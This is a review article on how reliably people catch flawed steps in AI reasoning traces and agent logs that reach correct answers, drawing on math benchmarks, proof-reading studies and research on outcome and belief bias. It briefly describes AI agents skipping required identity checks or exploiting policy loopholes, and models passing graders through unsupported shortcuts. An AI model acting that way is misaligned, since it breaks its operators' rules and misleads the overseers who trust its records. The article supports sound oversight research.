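# How well people detect errors in the intermediate steps of AI reasoning and agent trajectories

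## How can a correct answer rest on a wrong step?

Large language models usually write out some intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. When they run as agents, using software tools to book a flight or fix a program, they also leave a log of their actions. People read these records to grade the models, to produce training data for them, and to decide whether to rely on a particular result. They look largely for errors, some of which occur on the way to a correct result.

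Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right value, but crossing out digits is not a valid way to reduce a fraction. The valid way is to divide the top and bottom by 16. Anyone who checks only the answer will mark it correct. An AI agent can make a similar error. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund, and company rules require an identity check first. The agent skips the check but pays the right amount to the right person. The refund record looks the same as it would if the agent had followed the rules.

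### Traces, trajectories and outcomes

A *reasoning trace* is the working a model writes out before or with its answer. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's run: its messages, its tool calls, the results it received and the final state it left. The *outcome* is the final answer of a trace or the final state of an agent's task. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, illustrates the difference between trajectory and outcome with a flight booking. The agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

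A *step* is one unit of a trace or trajectory that a reviewer can judge by itself, such as a line of a derivation or a single action. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,400 model-written mathematics solutions with expert labels. Some models broke their solutions into short fragments and others into long paragraphs, so another model re-divided the solutions before the experts labelled them.

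Outcome and reasoning can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 16/64 reduced by dividing by 16; refund paid after the identity check | The sixes crossed out; refund paid without the check |
| Wrong outcome | No mistake in the working, but a faulty answer key or task | A mistake that carries through to the result |

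The odd-looking combination in the bottom left cell does occur. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected model solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense, so a flawless derivation would have been marked wrong. This also happens with agents. According to Anthropic, its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

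A test that checks only outcomes cannot detect the case in the top right cell. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) score runs in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, by comparing the final database with a target and checking that the agent told the customer certain facts. They acknowledge that a run may pass without being successful, since the agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. Anthropic's sample refund task closes a similar gap by also requiring the agent to call the identity-check tool.

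### How the answer survives

Sometimes a mistake doesn't affect the quantity the question asks for. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions with correct answers from a small model trained with rewards only for final answers, and sorted the faults into six kinds. They illustrate one kind with a solution that computes x = −5 when the true value is 5. The question asks for |x|, so the wrong sign doesn't change the answer. Errors can also cancel. In one trace from the physics set, a model put the same spurious factor into two parts of a calculation, and the two copies multiplied to one.

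A model can also have the answer before it has an argument. Mang and colleagues use the term *Miracle Steps* for places where a derivation fails but the correct expression appears anyway. To find out where such answers come from, they barred the model from writing any working and checked whether its top 64 candidate answers to each problem included the correct one. They did for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% of those with other kinds of fault. On the AIME, one of the competitions they drew on, there are a thousand possible answers, so 64 random picks would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorised answers are probably a significant part of the explanation. The result is consistent with that, but it cannot cleanly separate a remembered answer from a well-informed guess.

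Some shortcuts resemble guessing but are harder to call errors. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions that reach the answer by search, enumeration or a recalled formula where the problem called for a derivation. In one case, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six in a row gave the right product. Nothing in this solution is false, and the final multiplication proves the answer because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues still count it as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. That is a fair complaint about what a benchmark measures, but it doesn't identify a false step, so rates of shortcut-taking are not rates of error.

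Other solutions rely on a true claim that they never prove. A model checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it is even for every n. Or, when asked to find the triangle with the largest area, it assumes without proof that the triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true. The most common fault that Mang and colleagues recorded (34 of 131) was using an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

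Whether a gap like this counts as an error depends on the labelling rules. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to treat a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, an unsupported but plausible claim is acceptable, and only a false one is an error. The same solution could therefore be labelled as flawed in one data set but not in the other.

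The schemes also differ on whether to count errors that the model later corrects. In one physics trace, the model asserted that a quantum object had rank one, worked out several steps later that its rank was d, and continued correctly from there. Yeadon and colleagues count the early assertion as an error even though the model corrected it. *OPV* (2025) instructs an AI verifier to count a step as correct if a later revision fixes it.

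The physics set suggests that not all these traces reached the right answer by luck. It contains 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, which Yeadon and colleagues sorted by the part the false step played. Eight errors were repaired or belonged to an exploratory branch, seven concerned side claims that the answer did not depend on, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the requested result unchanged. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to count how many values in a spectrum lie below 14, and it wrongly argued that the values come in identical pairs. The count was still right because the two values that mattered, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both under 14.

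### Measuring whether a reviewer finds the error

*Detection* means correctly saying that a trace or trajectory contains an error. *Localisation* means naming the step that contains it, which is much harder. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI models read the physics traces without an answer key. On average, the models flagged 62% of the flawed traces but named the right step in only 26%.

Measuring detection requires both the *hit rate*, the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. False alarms can outnumber real errors among flagged steps. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a hand check of 90 steps that an AI checker had marked as wrong in solutions that reached the right answer. About 44% were real errors, most of which the solution never corrected. The rest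 were sound steps, including plain restatements of the problem and lines that the software had split awkwardly.

A reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and is useless. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ ("d-prime"), therefore combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula is based on a model in which a reviewer feels some suspicion about every item, feels more on average about flawed ones, and flags an item when the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for flawed and sound items, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and does not depend on the reviewer's threshold. A reviewer who flags flawed and sound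 items equally often has a d′ of 0.

Two of the AI monitors in the physics study illustrate how d′ is calculated, and the calculation is the same for people. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97.2% of the flawed traces but also 92.2% of the sound ones, so its d′ is 1.91 − 1.42 = 0.49. Fable 5 flagged only 72.6% of the flawed traces but just 3.9% of the sound ones, so its d′ is 0.60 − (−1.76) = 2.36. Fable 5 is therefore much better at telling flawed traces from sound ones, even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the higher hit rate.

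Even d′ can mislead if it pools all flawed traces. Yeadon and colleagues consider a checker that reads no reasoning and flags every trace whose answer differs from the key. In their data, it catches all 83 wrong-answer traces and none of the 24 flawed traces with right answers. Its hit rate is 78% with no false alarms, and its d′ is infinite because z(0) is minus infinity. A hit rate measures how well a reviewer checks reasoning only when it is calculated separately for right-answer traces, or when the reviewer has no way to judge the answer.

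### Why most schemes mark only the first error

Once a trace contains an error, it is unclear how to label the steps after it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that concludes x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra in the later steps may be valid even though it uses the wrong number. An annotator could defend labeling those steps correct, since each follows from the one before, or incorrect, since what they state is untrue. Asking annotators only for the *first error*, the earliest wrong step, avoids this ambiguity.

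*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, also labels the steps that follow a mistake. Annotators mark a step correct if it only restates an earlier mistake, and incorrect if it uses the mistake to advance the argument. If a model reports a dog's bark that is not in the recording and later picks its answer because of the bark, they mark the later step incorrect too and record the imagined bark as the root cause. The distinction is sensible, but it requires annotators to decide whether each later step relies on the mistake or only repeats it.

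First-error marking can miss the error that determines the result. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a height is misread as 2R instead of R in step 2, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. Under their rule, annotators label step 2. They chose this rule to spare annotators a second, less reliable judgement about which error caused the result. For failed agent runs, the corresponding notion is the *root-cause step*, the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is never repaired. Identifying that step requires a judgement about causes.

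### How common such traces are

Zheng and colleagues measured how many solutions with correct final answers were flawed, using labels on which at least three experts agreed. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH competition problems, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources. It rose with difficulty for every model they tested. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so these levels are out of date.

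Newer models still produce such traces. In the physics set, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right answer in 154 of 237 attempts, and 24 of those traces (16%) contained a false step. The 16% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 52%, because the subject is different and the physics rules let unsupported claims pass. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that they had the reference answers when they settled their labels and may have missed subtle errors in right-answer traces, so the true share could be higher.

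Ren and colleagues counted shortcuts separately, using an AI judge, and found them in between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model. On a sample that experts had also labelled, the judge's total was close to theirs (32% against 35%), but it caught only 61% of the cases they had identified. About a third of its flags were therefore on solutions the experts considered free of shortcuts.

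Training that rewards only correct final answers also reinforces the faulty reasoning that sometimes produces them. Mang and colleagues compared this kind of training with training that scored the whole solution. They measured the share of 2024 AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and properly argued, which was 26.7% with the first method and 62.6% with the second. A bad step that was harmless once may also cause harm on the next task. Crossing out the sixes gives the correct answer for 16/64, but it turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong. Similarly, an agent that issues a refund without an identity check may next time send it to someone who isn't the customer. *Process supervision*, which gives training feedback on each step instead of only on the outcome, is meant to address these problems, but it needs a reliable way to tell which steps are wrong.

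## How often do people catch a flawed step when the answer is right?

The most direct measurement comes from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), in which ordinary adults graded short solutions to school mathematics problems. Every solution in the paper's dataset, Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR), reaches the expected answer but contains a flaw in the reasoning. The paper mainly studies AI models, most of which graded these solutions less accurately than people did. The human results are harder to interpret than they look, largely because of how the flaws got into the solutions.

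### Four ways to spoil a solution

Sun and colleagues took problems with correct worked solutions from ProcessBench and two older collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They damaged each one in one of four ways and checked the results by hand. The full dataset has 1,001 items, with between 228 and 259 for each kind of damage.

To create a *missing premise*, they deleted a fact from the question but left the solution unchanged, so the solution relies on information the question no longer gives. To create *shuffled reasoning*, they put the steps in random order. For example, in a problem about a man who watches a 52-hour show over several days, the shuffled solution starts by adding 22 hours to 11 hours and only later works out where those numbers come from.

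To create *missing reasoning* errors, the researchers removed an essential step from the solution. In one example, the problem is to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike ride. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the correct answer, 25, without the step that subtracts 15.

For *circular reasoning*, they had the AI model Gemini 3 Flash write a new solution that asserts the answer in pompous language instead of deriving it. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution gives the number of trucks as 20, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium".

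None of these methods is designed to introduce a false calculation. Every line of a shuffled solution is still true, and most readers of Henry's solution could supply the missing subtraction. Jeff's solution even includes the observation that 20, once doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60. That is enough to check the answer, so a grader could defend giving it full marks. A strict teacher would deduct marks for these flaws, but they are unlike the false steps in Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces.

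### The grading experiment

Sun and colleagues recruited 195 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. The participants were 21 to 78 years old and had at least a high-school education. All had completed more than 50 tasks on the site with an approval rate above 99%, so they were probably more conscientious than a random sample of the public.

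All the problems in this part of the study came from GSM8K. Each participant solved three problems from scratch and graded nine solutions: three sound ones, three from VAIR, and three with both a flaw and a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong-answer solutions and was instructed to make a plausible mistake in each, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong formula or a misreading of the question. No participant saw the same problem twice, and half of them graded solutions before solving problems.

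Grades ran from 0 to 3, and only a solution with nothing wrong with it got a 3. The researchers counted any lower grade as a judgement that the solution was flawed. Participants saw six example gradings, all based on a question about how many of 24 pupils are catching up on homework. A solution that reached the right answer but gave its steps in an illogical order got a 1. For a version of the question with no numbers, a solution that gave an answer got a 0, and one that called the question unsolvable got a 3. The other three examples were a correct solution, one with a mistake in the last subtraction, and one that was wrong throughout.

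Participants received $10 for the session, which took a median of 38 minutes, plus 10 cents for each item they got right. They could use a calculator but not AI.

They gave less than full marks to 74.5% of the VAIR solutions and to 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers. They gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions. When they solved problems themselves, they got 80.8% right.

In the terms of the previous section, the hit rate was 74.5% when the answer was right and 80.3% when it was wrong. Both cases share a false-alarm rate of 100 − 83.1 = 16.9%, because there was only one set of sound solutions. This gives a d′ of 0.66 − (−0.96) = 1.62 for VAIR solutions and 0.85 − (−0.96) = 1.81 for wrong-answer solutions. These values pool everyone's judgements because three solutions of each kind are too few to calculate d′ for each person.

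A d′ of 1.62 is respectable. The participants passed about a quarter of the VAIR solutions, whereas people who looked only at the final number would have passed nearly all of them. But two out of every three solutions they graded were flawed, and few real reviewers see such a high share. If 16 in every 100 right-answer solutions were flawed, as in Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces, and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, reviewers would flag about 12 of the 16 flawed solutions and about 14 of the 84 sound ones. More than half their flags would be mistaken.

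### Did the right answer make the flaws harder to catch?

The 5.8-point difference between 80.3% and 74.5% is only weak evidence that a correct answer makes a flawed step harder to catch. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but only barely. Each percentage is based on about 585 judgements. If these were all independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made three judgements of each kind and about ten people graded each solution, so the judgements weren't fully independent.

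The bigger problem is that the two sets contain different flaws. The wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes, while the VAIR solutions have a gap, a jumbled order, an empty argument or an unsolvable question. People might have caught fewer flaws in VAIR because the answer was right, or because these flaws are subtler. Some of the VAIR flaws might also have been easier to catch, in which case the effect of the answer would be larger than 5.8 points. To isolate that effect, a test would show two groups the same flawed working and change only the final number. Sun and colleagues did this with AI models but not with people.

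Missing steps may account for the whole difference. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy on these was close to chance. If it was 50%, and the four kinds of flaw were equally common among the 60 VAIR solutions in the experiment, people must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds to average 74.5%. That is a slightly higher rate than when the answer was wrong.

Participants did better than "close to chance" suggests. They marked down only 17% of the sound solutions, whereas a coin toss would mark down half, so they were about three times as likely to mark down a solution with a missing step as a sound one. A hit rate of exactly 50% would give a d′ of 0.96. They could evidently tell that something was wrong in many of the solutions with a missing step, but often not enough to withhold the top grade.

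It's also debatable whether participants should have marked the solution down for its missing step. The six worked gradings showed how to score shuffled steps and missing premises but not missing steps, although the written scale did mention "logical leaps". A participant who filled in Henry's subtraction and gave the solution a 3 was no more lenient than Yeadon and colleagues' labelling rules, but the study counts this as a miss.

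Two features of the task make it even harder to tell what role the answer played. First, participants saw only a problem and a solution, so they had to work out for themselves whether the answer was right. They got about a fifth of the problems wrong when solving them, so some presumably didn't know that a VAIR answer was correct. Second, the answer in the missing-premise items isn't really correct, because the question as shown has no answer. Anyone who tried to solve it would have got stuck and noticed the flaw that way.

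The scoring is also generous because it counts a grade of 2 as detection whatever the reason for it, so a participant who disliked the wording of a sound step got credit for catching a flaw elsewhere. For wrong-answer solutions, a participant could notice the wrong total and deduct marks without finding the mistake. The study didn't measure how often people could have named the faulty step.

Sun and colleagues emphasize that people were only about 6 points worse at grading VAIR solutions (74.5%) than at solving the problems (80.8%), and they conclude that human reasoners "robustly evaluate flawed reasoning". But these scores are further apart than they appear, because a person who guesses can be right half the time about whether a solution deserves full marks but will almost never solve a word problem.

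The conditions also favoured the graders. The problems were easy, the solutions were short, and the instructions stated clearly that a right answer could still lose marks. People who read a model's working to decide whether to use its answer have usually had no such instruction. The 74.5% is best taken as what attentive adults can achieve when they understand the material and know that the reasoning counts.

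### Students and mathematicians checking proofs

Research on mathematics teaching offers harder material in studies of *proof validation*, which means judging whether an argument proves its theorem. When the theorem is true and the reader knows it or can easily believe it, the task resembles checking a trace with a right answer, because any fault has to be in the steps.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n, and two of them succeeded. They then judged four arguments for the same theorem that earlier students had handed in for a take-home test.

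Argument (b) is valid. If n is not a multiple of 3, it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and each of these is one more than a multiple of 3. So n² isn't a multiple of 3 either.

The other three fail. Argument (a) splits the numbers into odd and even, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and uses n for two different numbers in one equation. Argument (c) goes from n² = 3x to n·n = 3x, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The last step is the theorem itself, with no reason given. The same step fails for 4, because 6·6 = 4·9 but 4 does not divide 6. Argument (d) starts with n² as a multiple of 3 and immediately sets n = 3m, which assumes the result to be proved. The rest of it shows roughly the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is.

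The students gave a verdict on each argument after a first reading and again at several later points in an interview of about an hour. At first, 15 of their 32 verdicts were correct, and by the end 26 were. Selden and Selden comment that on a test, without encouragement to reflect, the students would probably have done about as well as if they had guessed. This is a little harsh, since nine of the first verdicts were "unsure" and 15 of the other 23 were correct.

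Nine years later, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four arguments to 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at a British university. These readers worked alone at a screen with no time limit and had to judge each argument "valid" or "invalid". The table shows how many readers rejected each argument.

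| Argument | Selden and Selden, first verdict (8 students) | Selden and Selden, final verdict (8 students) | Inglis and Alcock, undergraduates (18) | Inglis and Alcock, mathematicians (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Irrelevant cases, confused algebra | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| (b) Valid proof | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| (c) Crucial step missing | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| (d) Assumes the conclusion | 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 |

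Arguments (a) and (d) both contain clear mistakes. Students in the American study at first correctly rejected them 6 times out of 16 (38%), and the British undergraduates correctly rejected them 16 times out of 36 (44%). The numbers are small, but in both studies, undergraduates reading alone missed more than half of these errors.

Inglis and Alcock also used two other arguments. One is a supposed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It fails because a single sentence falsely states that every number leaving remainder 1 is divisible by a prime that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, as did 10 of the 18 undergraduates.

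The undergraduates rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes in 26 of 54 judgments, a hit rate of 48%. Seven of them also rejected the valid proof (b), a false-alarm rate of 39%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, barely better than guessing, although one valid proof is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. VAIR's graders had less training in mathematics but a d′ of 1.62, presumably because grade-school arithmetic was well within their abilities.

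The largest improvement in the American interviews came on argument (d), which two students rejected at first and seven at the end. One student first said "I think that's a proof". The interviewer, who also taught the course, kept asking about details. After 30 seconds of silence the student changed her mind, and when the interviewer asked where the m had come from, she saw that the argument had started in the wrong place. Selden and Selden attribute much of the improvement to such exchanges. A teacher's repeated questions may hint that something is wrong, but the students didn't simply become more suspicious, because none rejected the valid proof in the end.

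Spending more time does not guarantee a correct judgment. Another student spent 15 minutes on argument (a) and then accepted it. Most students worried about a line of algebra in that argument that contains four errors, none of which affects whether the argument works. They generally checked calculations and notation and rarely asked whether the argument as a whole proved the right thing. Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves noticed that argument (d) proves the converse. This suggests that being able to solve the problem helps, but one of the two also misread argument (a) because it reminded her of her own failed first attempt.

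Inglis and Alcock tracked their readers' eye movements. Undergraduates and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but undergraduates spent 55% of it on formulas, against 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, they did this especially where a line needed a justification the text didn't give. They seem to have been checking whether each line followed from the last, though eye tracking only records where people looked.

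The 12 mathematicians caught every clear mistake, 36 out of 36, but disagreed about the other arguments. Five rejected the valid proof, and five accepted the argument with the missing step. They split six to six on a calculus argument. In an earlier study by Weber (2008), eight mathematicians were also unanimous on only two of the Seldens' four arguments.

Some of this could be carelessness, but Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found signs that mathematicians' standards also differ. They asked 109 research mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and again got substantial disagreement. They then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most did not change their minds, which is hard to explain if they had just overlooked the problem.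 Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

This disagreement may be limited to certain kinds of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong consensus on the typical ones. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered unusual.

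Missing steps therefore cause trouble for experts as well as for the public. Expertise helps readers recognise false statements, but it also makes it easier for them to fill in a missing step without objecting. The mathematicians who accepted argument (c) may have filled the gap from memory, since it is a standard fact that a prime dividing n·n must divide n. The undergraduates rejected (c) more often than the mathematicians did (14 out of 18 against 7 out of 12), but with such small groups the difference could easily be chance.

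### Errors planted in journal articles

Peer review offers evidence about longer documents. Several research teams have deliberately inserted errors into journal articles and counted how many the reviewers reported.

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to established reviewers. None of the reviewers found more than five, according to the overview *The Peer Review Process*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment, in which 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results of an invented manuscript failed to support its conclusions.

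The largest of these trials, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers that a journal had already accepted. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. This is roughly 30% of the major errors.

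Some reviewers were evidently more thorough or better at finding errors than others. For the paper with the average of 2.58, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others.

Schroter and colleagues had also assigned reviewers at random to one of two kinds of training or to none. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors afterwards than the untrained group, according to a summary on a site run by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes openness in life-science publishing. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may have made them more suspicious, whether or not it made them more perceptive. Counting the planted errors they caught cannot settle this, because it does not measure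 how often they flagged something that was correct.

The 30% figure isn't comparable with VAIR's 74.5%, because it counts individual errors, whereas VAIR's graders only had to say whether a solution contained a flaw. By that standard, a *BMJ* reviewer who reported three of the nine errors would have succeeded. Once reviewers have found enough to reject a paper, they also have little reason to list its other errors.

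### What carries over to AI output

The proof studies come closest to reviewing AI work on hard problems, because in both the conclusion may be acceptable and the reader may be unable to reach it alone. VAIR's graders could solve four problems out of five themselves, but only two of the Seldens' eight students could prove the theorem. Unless they specialize in the topic, people checking a model's answer to one of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam will usually be like the other six students, unable to solve the problem themselves.

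The student proofs, though, had visible defects, such as one letter standing for two numbers, and the undergraduates who read them noticed these even when they missed the main fault. Models usually write in conventional notation and tidy paragraphs, so a reviewer of AI output has fewer such cues. Undergraduates' habit of focusing on formulas could therefore hurt them more with AI output, since the formulas may be correct while the justification for a step is missing.

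Length matters as well. The proofs fit on a screen and the VAIR problems needed only a few lines of arithmetic, but models' working on difficult problems can be far longer. The peer-review trials are a better guide to what happens when specialists read many pages, some outside their main interest. However, those trials reveal little about the effect of a right answer, because the reviewers could not assume the paper's conclusion was correct, and judging it was part of their job.

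A trace with only one false step also gives its reader fewer chances to notice a problem. A reviewer with a 30% chance of finding each of nine major errors in a paper would find at least one about 96% of the time if the chances were independent. The real figure would be lower, since weak reviewers tend to miss several errors at once. If readers also have a 30% chance of spotting the single false step in a long trace, seven out of ten will miss it. Nobody has shown that the 30% figure applies to AI traces, but the calculation explains why experts who reliably recognize a bad paper could still miss one bad line in an otherwise sound derivation.

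## Why does a correct-looking outcome weaken scrutiny?

Sun and colleagues could not tell whether people missed more flaws in VAIR because the answers were right or because the flaws were subtler. Older psychology research gives reasons to expect that the right answers play a part. People tend to judge a decision by its outcome, accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and overlook things that seldom appear. Any of these habits could lead a reviewer to approve a flawed trace, but they work differently and lead to different predictions.

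### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision as better because it ended well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. One described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The physician has the same information in both versions of the case, but the operation succeeds in one and the man dies in the other.

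The students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, and rated it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Every student rated both versions at different points in the session, and many said they repeated their earlier answer from memory, so the design probably understated the effect.

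Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it should not. As a group, those seven still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given successes higher average ratings.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned, so a later experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

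*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the surgery case in a survey of 2,058 American adults, each of whom read only one version. The mean rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The success version gave the operation a death rate of 8%, compared with 2% in the failure version, so the riskier decision got the better rating. About a month later, the same people gave mean ratings of 1.64 and 1.04. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) also reproduced the bias, in a preregistered study of 692 people. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study that found it in experienced pilots, so experience doesn't seem to remove it.

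A reasoning trace resembles a series of decisions whose outcome is the final answer. If outcome bias applies to traces, reviewers who know the answer is right may notice a bad step but treat it leniently. For example, they might regard dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero as a matter of style, but call it an error if the answer were wrong.

People also seem to forgive a program's error more easily when it does no harm. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before. After a first choice, a program recommended one of two pictures. The participants then made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100. When the program recommended the wrong picture after a correct first choice, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if the final answer was wrong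 and 3.7 points if it was right. But participants could end up wrong in these trials only by taking the bad advice, so they may have been reacting to having been misled as much as to the result.

### Belief bias

Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes? The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because both premises could hold even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

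*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) used arguments like this one to study *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England, and most read the premises in a short prose passage. They had to assume the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the share of arguments they accepted.

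| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

An invalid argument with a believable conclusion is the counterpart of a flawed trace with a right answer. The students accepted between 66% and 92% of these arguments, but at most 13% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. For the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 66% in the second experiment.

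These figures also give a d′ if rejecting an invalid argument counts as a hit and rejecting a valid one counts as a false alarm. In the three experiments, d′ was 0, 0.67 and 0.90 for believable conclusions, and 1.30, 1.43 and 1.63 for unbelievable ones. It was 0 in the first experiment because students accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not they were valid. Believable conclusions therefore seem to have made students worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, as well as more willing to accept both. The comparison is a little uncertain because, with rates this close to 0% or 100%, d′ depends heavily on the assumption that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments.

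*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) describes two main explanations of belief bias. In the *selective scrutiny* account, people look at the conclusion and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. In the *misinterpreted necessity* account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, and may think it's enough that the premises don't rule it out.

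If selective scrutiny is the explanation, a reviewer who knows that the answer is right will barely examine the steps of a trace and will miss errors of every kind. If the explanation is misinterpreted necessity, the reviewer will examine the steps and notice one that contradicts something, but accept one that only fails to support what comes next. The second explanation would fit the trouble that both VAIR's graders and the mathematicians had with missing steps.

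Evans and colleagues recorded what students said about their reasoning. When students brought up information beyond the premises, they judged the argument almost entirely by whether they believed its conclusion. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that, in these recordings, belief had the most influence when students mentioned the conclusion first, and that those who began with the premises reasoned better. This fits selective scrutiny, although students may have invented some of their explanations afterwards.

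Evidence also suggests that people notice problems their final judgments don't show. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues, based on how long people spend inspecting parts of an argument, that they notice when logic and belief conflict and need extra time to resolve the conflict. If so, some reviewers who pass a flawed trace may have sensed a problem but accepted the trace because its answer looked correct.

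### Errors that seldom occur

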